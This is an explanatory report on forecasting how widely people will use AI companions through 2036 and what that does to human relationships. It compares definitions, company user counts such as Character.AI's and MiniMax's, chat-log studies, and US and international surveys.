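# Forecasting the adoption and social effects of AI companions to 2036

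## What an AI companion is and what a forecast about it must specify

An AI companion is an artificial intelligence system that people use for company, emotional support, friendship or romance. Most are chatbots, programs that converse in text or speech. Some companies sell chatbots built for this purpose. Replika offers a customisable virtual friend or partner, and Character.AI offers a large cast of invented characters. Many other people find company in a general assistant designed for a wide range of tasks, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Forecasters have begun to estimate how widely people will use AI companions by the 2030s, and researchers have begun to estimate how this use affects people's relationships with one another. Both sets of estimates depend heavily on who counts as a user.

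### Definition by product and definition by use

Most academic definitions start from the relationship the AI offers. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of apps that discourage users from leaving, distinguishes companions from other conversational AI by their social role as a friend, mentor, family member or romantic partner. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) says that companions, unlike assistants, respond with empathy rather than neutrally, have no particular task to finish, and are designed for a long-term bond.

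These contrasts describe the products better than they describe how people use them. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 people who spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, half of them on ChatGPT and half on Replika, and interviewed 30. Some treated ChatGPT as an emotional confidant, and some used Replika as a writing assistant. Because the survey covered only heavy users, it cannot show how common such uses are among ordinary users. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) notes that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same underlying systems, which leaves relational purpose as the main thing that distinguishes companions.

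The safer definition for a forecast, then, is based on use. "Companionship use" means any use of an AI system for company or emotional support, whereas a "dedicated companion app" is a product built and sold for companionship or character chat. Counting only the apps would miss a great deal, because *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), a scan of 110 companion platforms, found that general-purpose tools still dominate relationships of this kind. The drawback of counting by use is that it groups very different attachments together. De Freitas describes a study in which Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. In a similar study, ChatGPT users placed the assistant below all their human relationships.

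Legislators also define AI companions differently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, one House bill would cover only software whose primary purpose is to simulate friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapeutic talk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) uses capability instead, covering a system that gives humanlike answers, can meet "a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. That wording appears to include ChatGPT, because the exemption for productivity tools applies only to bots with no other use. New York's earlier law also refers to a chatbot's memory of the user and its unprompted messages, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's definition as slightly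 broader because it omits these. China's rules, which China Daily reported would take effect on 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuous emotional interaction. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that they exclude work assistants and question-answering services. Two regulators could therefore report very different numbers of companion users for the same assistant.

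### The main kinds

Replika, a dedicated companion app, centres on a continuing relationship. Users name the companion, design its appearance and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. Character platforms work more like interactive fiction. On Character.AI, people talk and role-play with characters they can customise, and services such as Candy.AI and SpicyChat AI sell adult versions. Related wellness chatbots, such as Wysa, lead users through exercises that draw on clinical techniques. Their makers present them as self-help, but a survey question about "emotional support" will also count their users.

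General assistants become companions more or less by default. The Congressional Research Service notes that they answer in a conversational tone, can recall earlier exchanges, and often do not steer away from emotional or intimate talk.

Toys and robots make up the remaining kind. ElliQ, a robot from Intuition Robotics, keeps older people company, and companions for this age group may also give reminders about medicines and appointments. Researchers disagree on whether such machines count as AI companions. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that covers "either a robot or a virtual conversational agent", while the Congressional Research Service mentions ElliQ but otherwise keeps to software.

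### From ELIZA to the general assistant

ELIZA, a program released in 1966 by Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords in the user's text and gave scripted replies, but soon became repetitive or incoherent when the conversation left its script. In the 1990s and 2000s, the electronic companions that companies sold were mostly physical objects, such as the Tamagotchi virtual pet, Sony's robot dog AIBO and the robot seal Paro. In 2014, Microsoft released Xiaoice, a chatbot for the Chinese market, and presented it as a friend to talk to.

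Replika followed in 2017 and grew popular during the social distancing of the COVID-19 pandemic. Character.AI and ChatGPT both opened to the public in 2022. They run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to reply fluently to almost anything. Two later episodes showed how attached some users had become. When Replika's owners removed erotic role-play, users' posts on Reddit became much sadder, and many wrote as though someone had died. When OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily restored it. De Freitas and colleagues compared the reactions and found stronger signs of loss among the Replika users. The OpenAI case may still matter more for a forecast, because the company had never sold ChatGPT as a companion.

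### What a forecast has to pin down

To be checkable, a forecast must specify a population, a behaviour, a frequency, a date and a way to settle the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its panel of AI experts a question that includes these details. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the question's full terms.

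| Part | The panel's question | What the choice leaves out or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Population | US adults | Omits teenagers and every other country |
| Behaviour | Using AI for companionship, by the person's own account | Includes general assistants, which a count of companion apps would miss |
| Frequency | At least once a day | Omits people who tried it once or turn to it now and then |
| Date | 1 January of 2028, 2031 and 2041 | 2036 falls midway between the last two |
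| Settlement | The most recent reliable national poll from the previous 12 months; failing that, a new survey of at least 1,000 adults | Counts people, where company figures usually count accounts |

An estimate of adoption can change by a factor of nearly three depending only on how often someone must use AI for companionship to be counted. *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) reports that 16% of US adults had ever used AI for companionship, based on a July 2025 survey of 1,437 people by the polling centre AP-NORC. Murphy and colleagues note that 6% in the same poll did so at least once a day. Among roughly 270 million American adults, those shares equal 43 million and 16 million people.

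The share of people who have ever used a companion will tend to climb even if interest collapses, because someone who tried one once in 2023 and disliked it still counts. Daily use can fall, and it is much closer to the behaviour that could alter a person's relationships, so it is the better quantity to forecast, though it is harder to measure. AP-NORC gives a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points, which applies to shares near one half. For a share near 6%, the margin is about 1.7 points, so a single poll of this size could easily miss a rise from 6% to 7%.

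Even a careful question can allow polls that measure different things. AP-NORC asked about "companionship" and let respondents decide what the word meant. The panel's settlement rules also accept polls that ask about emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey that the Congressional Research Service cites, 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice, but only 4% used them for companionship. A poll with the broader wording could therefore show growth since 2025 even if nobody's habits had changed.

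Researchers can partly reduce the effect of question wording by measuring the behaviour in more than one way. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of chatbot users, asked participants to pick their main reason for using a chatbot, then describe their relationship with it in their own words. It also calculated the share of sessions that were about companionship for participants who donated their chat histories, which gave 237 further measurements. A person can count as a companion user on one of these measures and not on another. Chat logs don't rely on memory or self-description, but people willing to share their private conversations are unlikely to be typical.

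Sometimes a forecast cannot be settled at all. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, MaxR (2021), in *What will be the largest customer base of a single romantic AI*, asked how many customers the biggest romantic AI companion would have before 2025. Eighty-three forecasters took part, and the community's estimate was 5.84 million. In February 2025 the site resolved the question as "Ambiguous". One possible reason is that its terms can be read in several ways. "Customer" might mean someone who had ever registered, someone who opened the app that month or someone who paid, and Replika might or might not count as a romantic AI, since some of its users want a friend and others want a lover.

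### Adoption and effect are separate questions

Knowing how many people use AI companions is not enough to tell how their relationships with other people change. A third of adults might chat with an assistant for a few minutes each evening and still see their friends as often as before. Or use might stay rare, but a small group of users might withdraw from other people almost entirely.

Displacement is companion use that reduces contact or closeness with other people, while supplementation is use that leaves human contact unchanged or increases it. The displacement rate measures both in terms of time, as the number of minutes of human contact lost for each minute spent with a companion. Suppose someone talks to a companion for 30 minutes a day and as a result spends 6 minutes less with other people. The displacement rate is 6 ÷ 30, or 0.2. If that person instead spent 3 minutes more with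 others as a result, the rate would be −0.1.

This rate ties the two questions together:

average contact lost per adult = share of adults who use companions × minutes per user × displacement rate

If 10% of adults used a companion for 30 minutes a day, and each minute of use replaced 0.2 minutes of contact with other people (all invented figures), the average adult would lose 0.6 minutes of contact a day, too little for any national survey to detect. Users would lose 6 minutes a day, or about 36 hours a year. The population average can therefore seem harmless even when the change for users is considerable. Minutes of contact also don't measure closeness. A couple may spend as many evenings together as before while one of them saves the important conversations for a chatbot.

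Loneliness needs to be measured separately from social contact. It is the felt gap between the relationships a person has and the ones they want, so the amount of time someone spends with others does not determine how lonely they are. A companion could make its user feel less lonely and also lead them to see fewer people, and a study that measured only one of these effects would miss the other.

### How researchers look for an effect

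The main obstacle is self-selection. People who choose AI companions may already differ from people who do not. If lonely people are more likely to download Replika, its users will be lonelier than average even if the app has no effect on loneliness or reduces it somewhat.

A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning participants by lot, some to use a companion and others to do something else. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, in loneliness and everything else, so a clear difference at the end comes from what the researchers assigned. What a study can show depends on its comparison group. The New York State Office for the Aging reported a 95% reduction in loneliness after a pilot with the ElliQ robot, but the pilot had no comparison group of similar people without the robot, so we can't tell how much of the reduction the robot caused. De Freitas raises a related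 concern about a four-week randomized trial of chatbot use that had no group without AI. Such a trial can show that one way of using a chatbot turns out worse than another, but not whether using a chatbot is worse than not using one. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay existing users to stop and compare them with users who continue.

Trials are usually short, and they treat a few people while everyone around them goes on as before. They provide little evidence about a society in which a person's friends have companions too.

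A long-term panel study questions the same people repeatedly without assigning them to treatments. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Repeated measurements help researchers see whether companion use comes before or after a rise in loneliness, but that order does not prove cause. For example, a divorce in March could lead someone both to a chatbot in April and to deeper loneliness in June. Participants also drop out of panels. Hwang and colleagues had users talk to a test chatbot once a week for four weeks and kept about three-quarters of them. If the people a companion has helped or harmed most are the ones who drop out, results from the remaining sample will be misleading.

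Studies measure loneliness on different scales, so researchers often convert their results into a standardized effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation on a loneliness questionnaire is 10 points and the group using an AI companion ends up 2 points lower on average than the comparison group, the effect size is 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the companion group would be less lonely than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the companion made no difference.

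## How many people the companion services reach

The two best-documented dedicated companion businesses are Character.AI and the pair of apps run by the Chinese company MiniMax. Each business reaches roughly 10 to 20 million users a month. General assistants such as ChatGPT reach hundreds of millions, and a small but uncertain share of that use is for companionship. Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, which each choose what unit to report.

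### Registered users and active users

A registered total counts everyone who ever opened an account, so it normally only grows. Monthly active users are those who opened the service at least once in a given month. MiniMax had to disclose both figures before it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. It runs two apps in which people talk with invented characters, Talkie for users outside China and Xingye for users in China. MiniMax's *History, Reorganization and Corporate Structure* dates their launches to June and September 2023.

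| Talkie and Xingye together | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative users at end of period | 10.4 million | 96.1 million | 147.1 million |
| New users | 10.4 million | 85.6 million | 51.0 million |
| Average monthly active users | 2.9 million | 14.7 million | 20.1 million |
| Users who paid at least once | 0.12 million | 0.59 million | 1.39 million |
| Revenue | $0.8 million | $19.5 million | $18.8 million |

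Monthly users were about 14% of the cumulative total in 2025, down from 28% in 2023. This ratio tends to fall as a service ages, because people who leave remain in the total. The two apps added 81.5 million users in the year to September 2025, but their average monthly audience in the first nine months of 2025 was only 7.7 million larger than in the same months of 2024. Most newcomers evidently did not stay, although this comparison does not give a true retention rate because averages lag behind sign-ups.

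Even the monthly figure is only an approximate count of people, because MiniMax counts devices for its apps. Someone who uses Talkie on a phone and a tablet counts as two users. The *Glossary of Technical Terms* in another social-app company's Hong Kong listing document defines users by account instead, which would make the same person one user.

The difference between cumulative and monthly users matters most for Xiaoice, Microsoft's chatbot for the Chinese market. It is known partly for a claim of hundreds of millions of users, which would put it far ahead of any other companion. If that figure includes everyone who has ever messaged it, many of them may have stopped years ago. At the ratio for Talkie and Xingye, 100 million cumulative users would mean about 14 million monthly users, and the number could be much lower for an older service.

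Replika reported more than 30 million registered users in 2024, according to *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how users react when companies change or withdraw their companions. Applying MiniMax's ratio of monthly to registered users would give Replika about 4 million monthly users, while Character.AI's ratio, which is nearer 7%, would give about 2 million. Both figures are guesses by analogy. The 2024 total also doesn't show whether Replika is growing or shrinking in 2026.

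### Character.AI's competing totals

Published counts of Character.AI's users range from 3.5 million to 233 million. The best evidence is the chief executive's sworn declaration to a US bankruptcy court in October 2026, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. Other figures come from a complaint that the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) filed against the company in January, and from two press reports, KrASIA's *Emotional companion apps stumble after early hype* and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

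| Count | What it covers | Date | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | Daily visitors | 2024 | Company figure, in Do and colleagues |
| 12 million | Monthly active users | October 2026 | Sworn declaration, in Rijo |
| Over 20 million | Monthly active users | January 2026 | Kentucky Attorney General |
| 21 million | User accounts included in the company's sale | December 2026 | The News International |
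| 163 million | Current and past users | October 2026 | Court motion, in Rijo |
| Over 180 million | Monthly visitors to the website | January 2026 | Kentucky Attorney General |
| 233 million | Labelled monthly active users | 2025 | KrASIA |

The two largest numbers probably count visits rather than people. Similarweb, a web traffic firm, estimates that the site's US visitors came an average of 26 times a month between August and October 2025, according to Sherwood News. At that rate, 180 million visits would come from about 7 million people, which is much closer to the smaller totals in the table.

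Character.AI's monthly audience appears to have fallen by about 40%, from 20 million to 12 million, but the timing is uncertain. Legal complaints often repeat a company's earlier publicity, and Rijo points out that the declaration does not date the 12 million. That figure could be from before or after Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025.

The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it warned users that it would close the platform if no suitable buyer came forward. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and the platform will keep running. The $24.7 million in cash is about $2 per monthly user. State regulators are contesting the sale ahead of a court hearing in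 December.

### Growth and decline elsewhere

MiniMax's 2026 figures do not show whether Talkie and Xingye are still growing. The revenue table in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) combines them with the company's other consumer products, including the video generator Hailuo AI. Total revenue from these products doubled to $42.6 million, and Hailuo AI is the only one the company credits by name for the increase.

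Sign-ups at MiniMax had already slowed by the end of 2025. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a cumulative total of 236 million users across all products in December, about 24 million more than in September, compared with a gain of 39 million in the same quarter of 2024. The company also cut its selling and distribution costs by 40% in 2025, so part of the slowdown may reflect less advertising rather than less interest.

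KrASIA's report on the Chinese market shows how far downloads and use can diverge. It cites the data provider Diandian for monthly downloads on Apple devices but doesn't explain how Diandian arrives at them. Between January and May 2025, monthly downloads of Xingye fell from 4.86 million to 930,000. Downloads of Maoxiang, a rival from TikTok's owner ByteDance, fell by 77%, but its daily users fell by only 17%, from 590,000 to 490,000. One leading companion app meanwhile cut its marketing budget by almost 90%. Downloads respond quickly to advertising, and many of the people who download an app because of advertising don't keep using it.

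For the same reason, download charts help identify newer services but don't show how many people use them each month. Insightrackr's *May 2026 Top AI Social* (2026) ranked Emochi first by downloads among AI social apps, ahead of Character.AI and BIMOBIMO. The firm's *Jun 2026 Top AI Social* (2026) found that downloads of Character.AI were falling while several apps that promised an AI girlfriend or partner climbed.

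There are many smaller services too. Do and colleagues found 152 apps in Google's app store that people could use for companionship, including some general-purpose chatbots. The store listed at least a million downloads for 79 of them. Character.AI, Talkie and Xingye together have about 32 million monthly users, or roughly 0.4% of the world's population, though this total combines figures from different dates and doesn't correct for people who use more than one of the three. The smaller apps would raise the total, but nobody has published their monthly user counts, so we can't tell by how much.

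### Time and money per user

Character.AI's chief executive told the bankruptcy court that active users spend about 120 minutes a day on the service. An earlier chief executive put the average at 80 minutes when the service had 20 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. If the company measured both averages in the same way, total time on the service fell by only 10%, from 1.6 billion to 1.44 billion minutes a day, while the audience shrank by 40%. Occasional users may have left, which would raise the average even if the remaining users spent no more time there.

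The average may also cover only the people who open the app on a given day. If a quarter of monthly users do so (an assumed share), 120 minutes each would average out to 30 minutes a day across all monthly users. Similarweb estimates that US visitors to the website make 26 visits a month and stay 18 minutes each time, or about 15 minutes a day. That figure leaves out the mobile app, where the heaviest users may be.

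Use appears to be much lighter in China. The research firm QuestMobile, cited by KrASIA, found that people opened the main companion apps on fewer than five days a month in the first half of 2024. An employee at one company told KrASIA that heavy marketing had once brought half of new users back on the second day, but that share soon fell to 20% or 30%. A companion app can therefore have millions of monthly users even if only a minority of them form anything like a continuing relationship with it.

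Few users pay. Rijo reports that Character.AI had about 139,000 subscribers in December 2024, or 0.7% of an audience of 20 million. For Talkie and Xingye, the table lists 1.39 million paying users in the first nine months of 2025. These payers accumulated over nine months, so dividing their number by the 20 million monthly users would overstate the paying share. At least 51 million users were active at some point in that period, counting only new users, so at most 2.7% paid. Those who paid spent about $5 each over the nine months.

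Advertising fills part of the gap. It provided 60% of Talkie and Xingye's revenue in the same period and nearly half of Character.AI's $5.3 million in August 2026. Total revenue per monthly user was only about 10 cents a month for the MiniMax apps and 44 cents for Character.AI, which was losing $8 million to $9 million a month on its operations. Running the AI models accounted for 45% of its costs. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its heavy legal bills. A dedicated app can therefore lose its users because its owner runs out of money, even if they would have stayed.

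### What conversation logs show about general assistants

General assistants reach far more people than companion services. The market-research firm Sensor Tower puts ChatGPT above 1 billion monthly users in 2026, according to nnewstech (2026), a blog that summarises a TechCrunch report. TechNode (2026) gives QuestMobile's figures for China in May: 382 million monthly users for ByteDance's Doubao, 167 million for Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek. These total 679 million, but QuestMobile counts only 499 million users of AI apps in the whole country. Many people evidently use more than one app, so adding up the audiences of different services would count them more than once.

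Most use of these assistants has little to do with companionship. In a 2025 OpenAI study of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, practical guidance accounted for 28.8% of use, information-seeking for 24.4% and writing for 23.9%. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages (summarised in Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). In June 2025 Anthropic classed just under 3% of conversations with its assistant Claude as affective, a category that includes emotional advice and coaching as well as companionship.

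These categories do not match companionship use exactly. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to word an apology to a sister is discussing a relationship, but not necessarily looking for company. A classifier that goes by topic would also label nightly chats about football as sport, even if the user mainly wanted company. The two companies' figures also use different units. OpenAI's 1.9% is a share of messages, so a long, intimate exchange counts for more than a quick question, whereas Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations, so each counts once.

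Do and colleagues present a quite different picture, citing audits of ChatGPT conversations that rank erotic and romantic role-play near the top of the uses observed. Differences between the samples may explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI can draw on the logs of its own service, while outside researchers usually depend on chats that people have donated or made public, which are less typical. OpenAI's larger sample is the better guide to typical use, though the company has an interest in how the public sees its product.

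### From a share of messages to a number of people

Suppose that ChatGPT's 1 billion monthly users send an average of 100 messages a month (an invented figure). Of those 100 billion messages, 1.9%, or 1.9 billion, would concern relationships and personal reflection. The number of people sending them depends on how many each person sends.

| Such messages per person per month | People needed to send 1.9 billion |
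|---|---|
| 2 | 950 million |
| 30, or one a day | 63 million |
| 100 | 19 million |
| 600, or twenty a day | 3.2 million |

The same 1.9% could come from nearly everybody raising a personal matter now and then, or from about 3 million people confiding in ChatGPT all day long. The people sending these messages outnumber Character.AI's entire monthly audience of 12 million if they each send fewer than about 158 a month on average, or about five a day. That seems likely, although many of them would be asking for advice and not regard ChatGPT as a companion.

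Zhao and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the share of conversations that are social can be much smaller than the share of users who have ever used AI socially. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and collected conversation histories from them. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations. Yet just 20.2% of the participants reported never having used AI for social purposes, so about 80% had done so at least once. The participants were regular users willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the 80% can't be applied to all ChatGPT users. It also includes people who used AI socially only once, so it is a much looser measure than daily use for companionship.

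Surveys, which count people directly, also suggest that more people use general assistants for companionship than use companion apps. By AP-NORC's figures, about 16 million American adults use AI for companionship every day, which is more people than use Character.AI worldwide in a month.

On rough figures, more people turn to ChatGPT than to Character.AI with personal matters, but people spend at least three times as many minutes on Character.AI as they do on personal matters in ChatGPT. Users of Chinese AI apps averaged 183 minutes a month, or about 6 minutes a day, according to QuestMobile. If ChatGPT's users spend about as long, and 1.9% of that time goes on relationships and personal reflection, the total is 114 million minutes a day. Character.AI's 12 million users would spend 360 million minutes a day, cautiously assuming that only a quarter of them open the app each day.

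## What surveys say about companionship use, and why they disagree

In national polls, the share of American adults who use AI for companionship ranges from 4% to 27%. The lowest figure is from Pew Research Center (2026), and the highest is from Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). AP-NORC (2025) found 16%.

Surveys of young people give higher figures that are just as far apart. According to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), the polling company Gallup found that 33% of 15- to 22-year-olds in 16 countries had used AI as a companion. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families about media, reported 72% for American teenagers.

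| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | July 2025 | 1,437 US adults | "About how often do you use artificial intelligence (AI) for" eight uses, one of them "Companionship" | 16% ever, 6% at least daily; about 25% ever at ages 18 to 29 |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" | 4% "For companionship", 10% "For emotional support or advice" |
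| Elon University | May 2026 | 4,031 US adults who use the internet | "Which ways have you used AI in the past 6 months?", with seven uses that count, including entertainment | 27% at least one of the seven |
| Gallup, in Gault | May to August 2026 | About 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Use of AI as a companion | 33% have done so; 93% have a strong in-person friendship |
| Common Sense Media | April and May 2025 | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | "How often do you interact with AI companions?" | 72% ever, 52% at least a few times a month, 13% daily |

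Sampling error explains little of the spread. The margin is about 0.6 points for Pew's 4% and 2.6 points for AP-NORC's 16%.

### The same word with different neighbours

AP-NORC's figure for companionship use is four times Pew's, and neither survey defined "companionship". The gap is unlikely to reflect a real fall in use between July 2025 and February 2026, because the share of adults who told Pew they interact with AI at least once a day rose from 46% to 51% over roughly the same months.

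The surveys probably disagree mainly because the other items on their lists differed. AP-NORC's seven other uses included writing emails, shopping and entertainment, so companionship was the only obvious choice for someone who had asked ChatGPT for comfort after a bad week. Pew's respondents could choose "emotional support or advice" instead. Between 10% and 14% of adults chose at least one of Pew's two items, depending on how many chose both, which is fairly close to AP-NORC's 16%.

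Pew also showed its list of uses only to the 49% of respondents who said they used a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". A Replika user who thinks of Replika as a friend, or a widower who chats to a smart speaker, might have answered no and never seen the companionship question. AP-NORC asked everyone about using AI in general for companionship. It also offered a scale of frequencies, while Pew offered yes or no. Nearly half of AP-NORC's 16% chose the lowest frequency of use, "less often", and some of them may have tried a companion once out of curiosity.

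Careless answers are another problem, especially for rare behaviour. AP-NORC discarded 89 interviews in which people skipped half the questions, raced through the survey or gave the same answer down every grid. Even then, 2% of the remaining respondents said they used AI "almost constantly" for companionship. The same share said they used it almost constantly for shopping and for creating or editing images, which is hard to believe. If 4% of adults truly used AI for company every day, and 2% of everyone else ticked a daily option by mistake, the poll would show about 6%.

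### A list that includes amusement

Elon counted people as "AI companion users" if they used a chatbot at least occasionally and had used AI for any of seven purposes in the past six months. Multiplying each item's share by 27% gives a rough figure for all adults who use the internet.

| Use in the past six months | Share of Elon's companion users | Share of internet-using adults |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
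| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Company when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Role-playing situations they might face | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

Elon and Pew report similar figures for individual uses. Elon's 10% for personal advice matches Pew's 10% for emotional support or advice, and its 5% for company when lonely is close to Pew's 4% for companionship. If Elon had left entertainment off the list, its total would have been between 10% and 27%, depending on how many people chose only entertainment. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), which ran the poll at Elon, describes the whole 27% in its announcement as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI, although that figure includes people who only occasionally use AI for entertainment.

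Wording changed the answers even within this poll. Given three descriptions of their relationship with AI, 17% of Elon's companion users chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante" and 45% chose "just a tool". When later asked whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes. On a list of uses, 20% ticked loneliness, but 38% agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". Survey respondents tend to agree with statements put to them, so the 38% figure is probably too high.

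Surveys also disagree about emotional attachment. In Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*, a November 2025 poll of 1,000 US adults, 6% said they had at some point felt "an emotional or romantic connection" with a chatbot. In Elon's poll, 36% of companion users, or about 10% of online adults, agreed that they felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool.

### Who answers the polls

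AP-NORC and Pew recruit their panels by random sampling. YouGov, which does Elon's fieldwork, interviews people from online panels and matches and weights them to resemble the population in age, sex, race, education and a few other traits. People who join online panels may be keener on technology than others of the same age and education, and weighting cannot fully correct for that.

Random recruitment also has a weakness, because most people refuse or drop out, and AP-NORC's cumulative response rate was only 2.7%. Still, the two kinds of panel gave similar results when the questions were similar, so the choice of panel probably explains less of the gap than the list of uses does.

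### What people report and what their chats contain

Some people may not want to admit that they turn to a chatbot for company. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford study first titled *The Rise of AI Companions*, provides the clearest evidence of a gap between survey answers and behaviour. Its 1,131 participants were all American adults who use Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. Among those who donated chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that an AI classifier labelled as companionship.

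Embarrassment may explain part of this gap, but the study doesn't separate its effect from other causes. Asking only for people's main reason also misses those who use chatbots mostly for entertainment but partly for company. The chat-log measure overcounts, because donors gave about 20 sessions each on average and one companion-like session was enough to count a donor as a companion user. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68.0% of sessions, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companion-like talk can be part of a story rather than an ongoing relationship.

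One of their figures is also hard to reconcile with the others. They report that 47.8% of people who did not name companionship as their main use had a companionship conversation. That fits with the overall figure of 92.9% only if at least 86% of the donors had named companionship, which would make the donors very unlike the rest of the sample.

Scaling up the national polls by the same factor of eight would therefore be a mistake. Character.AI's users have all chosen a service built for character chat, and the national polls asked about any companionship use rather than the main use. Reluctance to admit companionship use also cannot easily explain why AP-NORC and Pew disagree. Both polls asked about companionship explicitly, and most respondents to each answered online, with no interviewer to embarrass them. Pew found that 14% of people who avoid chatbots gave fear of being judged as a major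 or minor reason, but that figure is for chatbots in general, and admitting to a chatbot girlfriend is presumably harder.

### Teenagers and other countries

Common Sense Media's 72% figure is based on a very broad definition. The survey described AI companions to teenagers as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Role-play with characters from a favourite show counted, and so did ChatGPT or Claude if teenagers used them as companions. Axios reported the result as 72% using AI "for companionship", but the figure would include a teenager who had once chatted with a cartoon character out of curiosity.

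The share of teens using AI companions daily was 13%, according to *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary by the California School Boards Association. Even that looks high next to Gallup's results. About 20% of the young people Gallup surveyed in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used AI for any purpose at least once a day. Together, the two figures would mean that nearly two-thirds of young daily users talk to a companion, which seems unlikely, although the age groups differ. Pew Research Center also published a report on American teenagers in February 2026, and its *Americans and AI* (2026) notes that searching for information is one of their top uses of chatbots.

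Gallup's survey is the broadest source on other countries. *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives its sample size as 15,925. Companionship was a much less common use of AI than looking up information (82%) or asking for advice (68%). Most companion users must have had at least one strong in-person friendship, because 93% of the young people surveyed had one, and even if all the others had used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users.

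Young people in several other countries use AI more than those in the English-speaking ones. Gault reports that almost 40% in Brazil and around 35% in Japan and Italy use it daily, though these figures again cover use for any purpose. Opinions of AI companions varied even more. Nearly half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high-quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

A second international survey, by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, gives a similar total. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports that more than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries said they had an AI companion. Most of those who had one said it was easier to open up to it than to some friends or family members. Neither total measures how many people use a companion every day.

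### A generation or a stage of life

Among adults, use drops most sharply around age 50. The Pew columns below come from *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Age | Companionship (Pew) | Emotional support or advice (Pew) | Searching for information (Pew) | Any of seven uses (Elon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 7% | 20% | 54% | 36% |
| 30 to 49 | 6% | 13% | 53% | 38% |
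| 50 to 64 | 2% | 4% | 37% | 17% |
| 65 and over | 1% | 2% | 20% | 14% |

The AP-NORC poll found a similar pattern. About a quarter of adults under 30 had used AI for companionship, according to an Associated Press story carried by Cheddar. The story's figures imply that about 14% of adults 30 and older had done so. AP-NORC interviewed only 386 people under 30, so the true share for that group could be anywhere from about 19% to 31%.

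Older people are less likely to use chatbots at all, but that explains only part of the age gap in companionship use. For every 100 adults under 30 who search for information with a chatbot, about 13 use one for companionship. Among those aged 50 and over, the figure is about 5.

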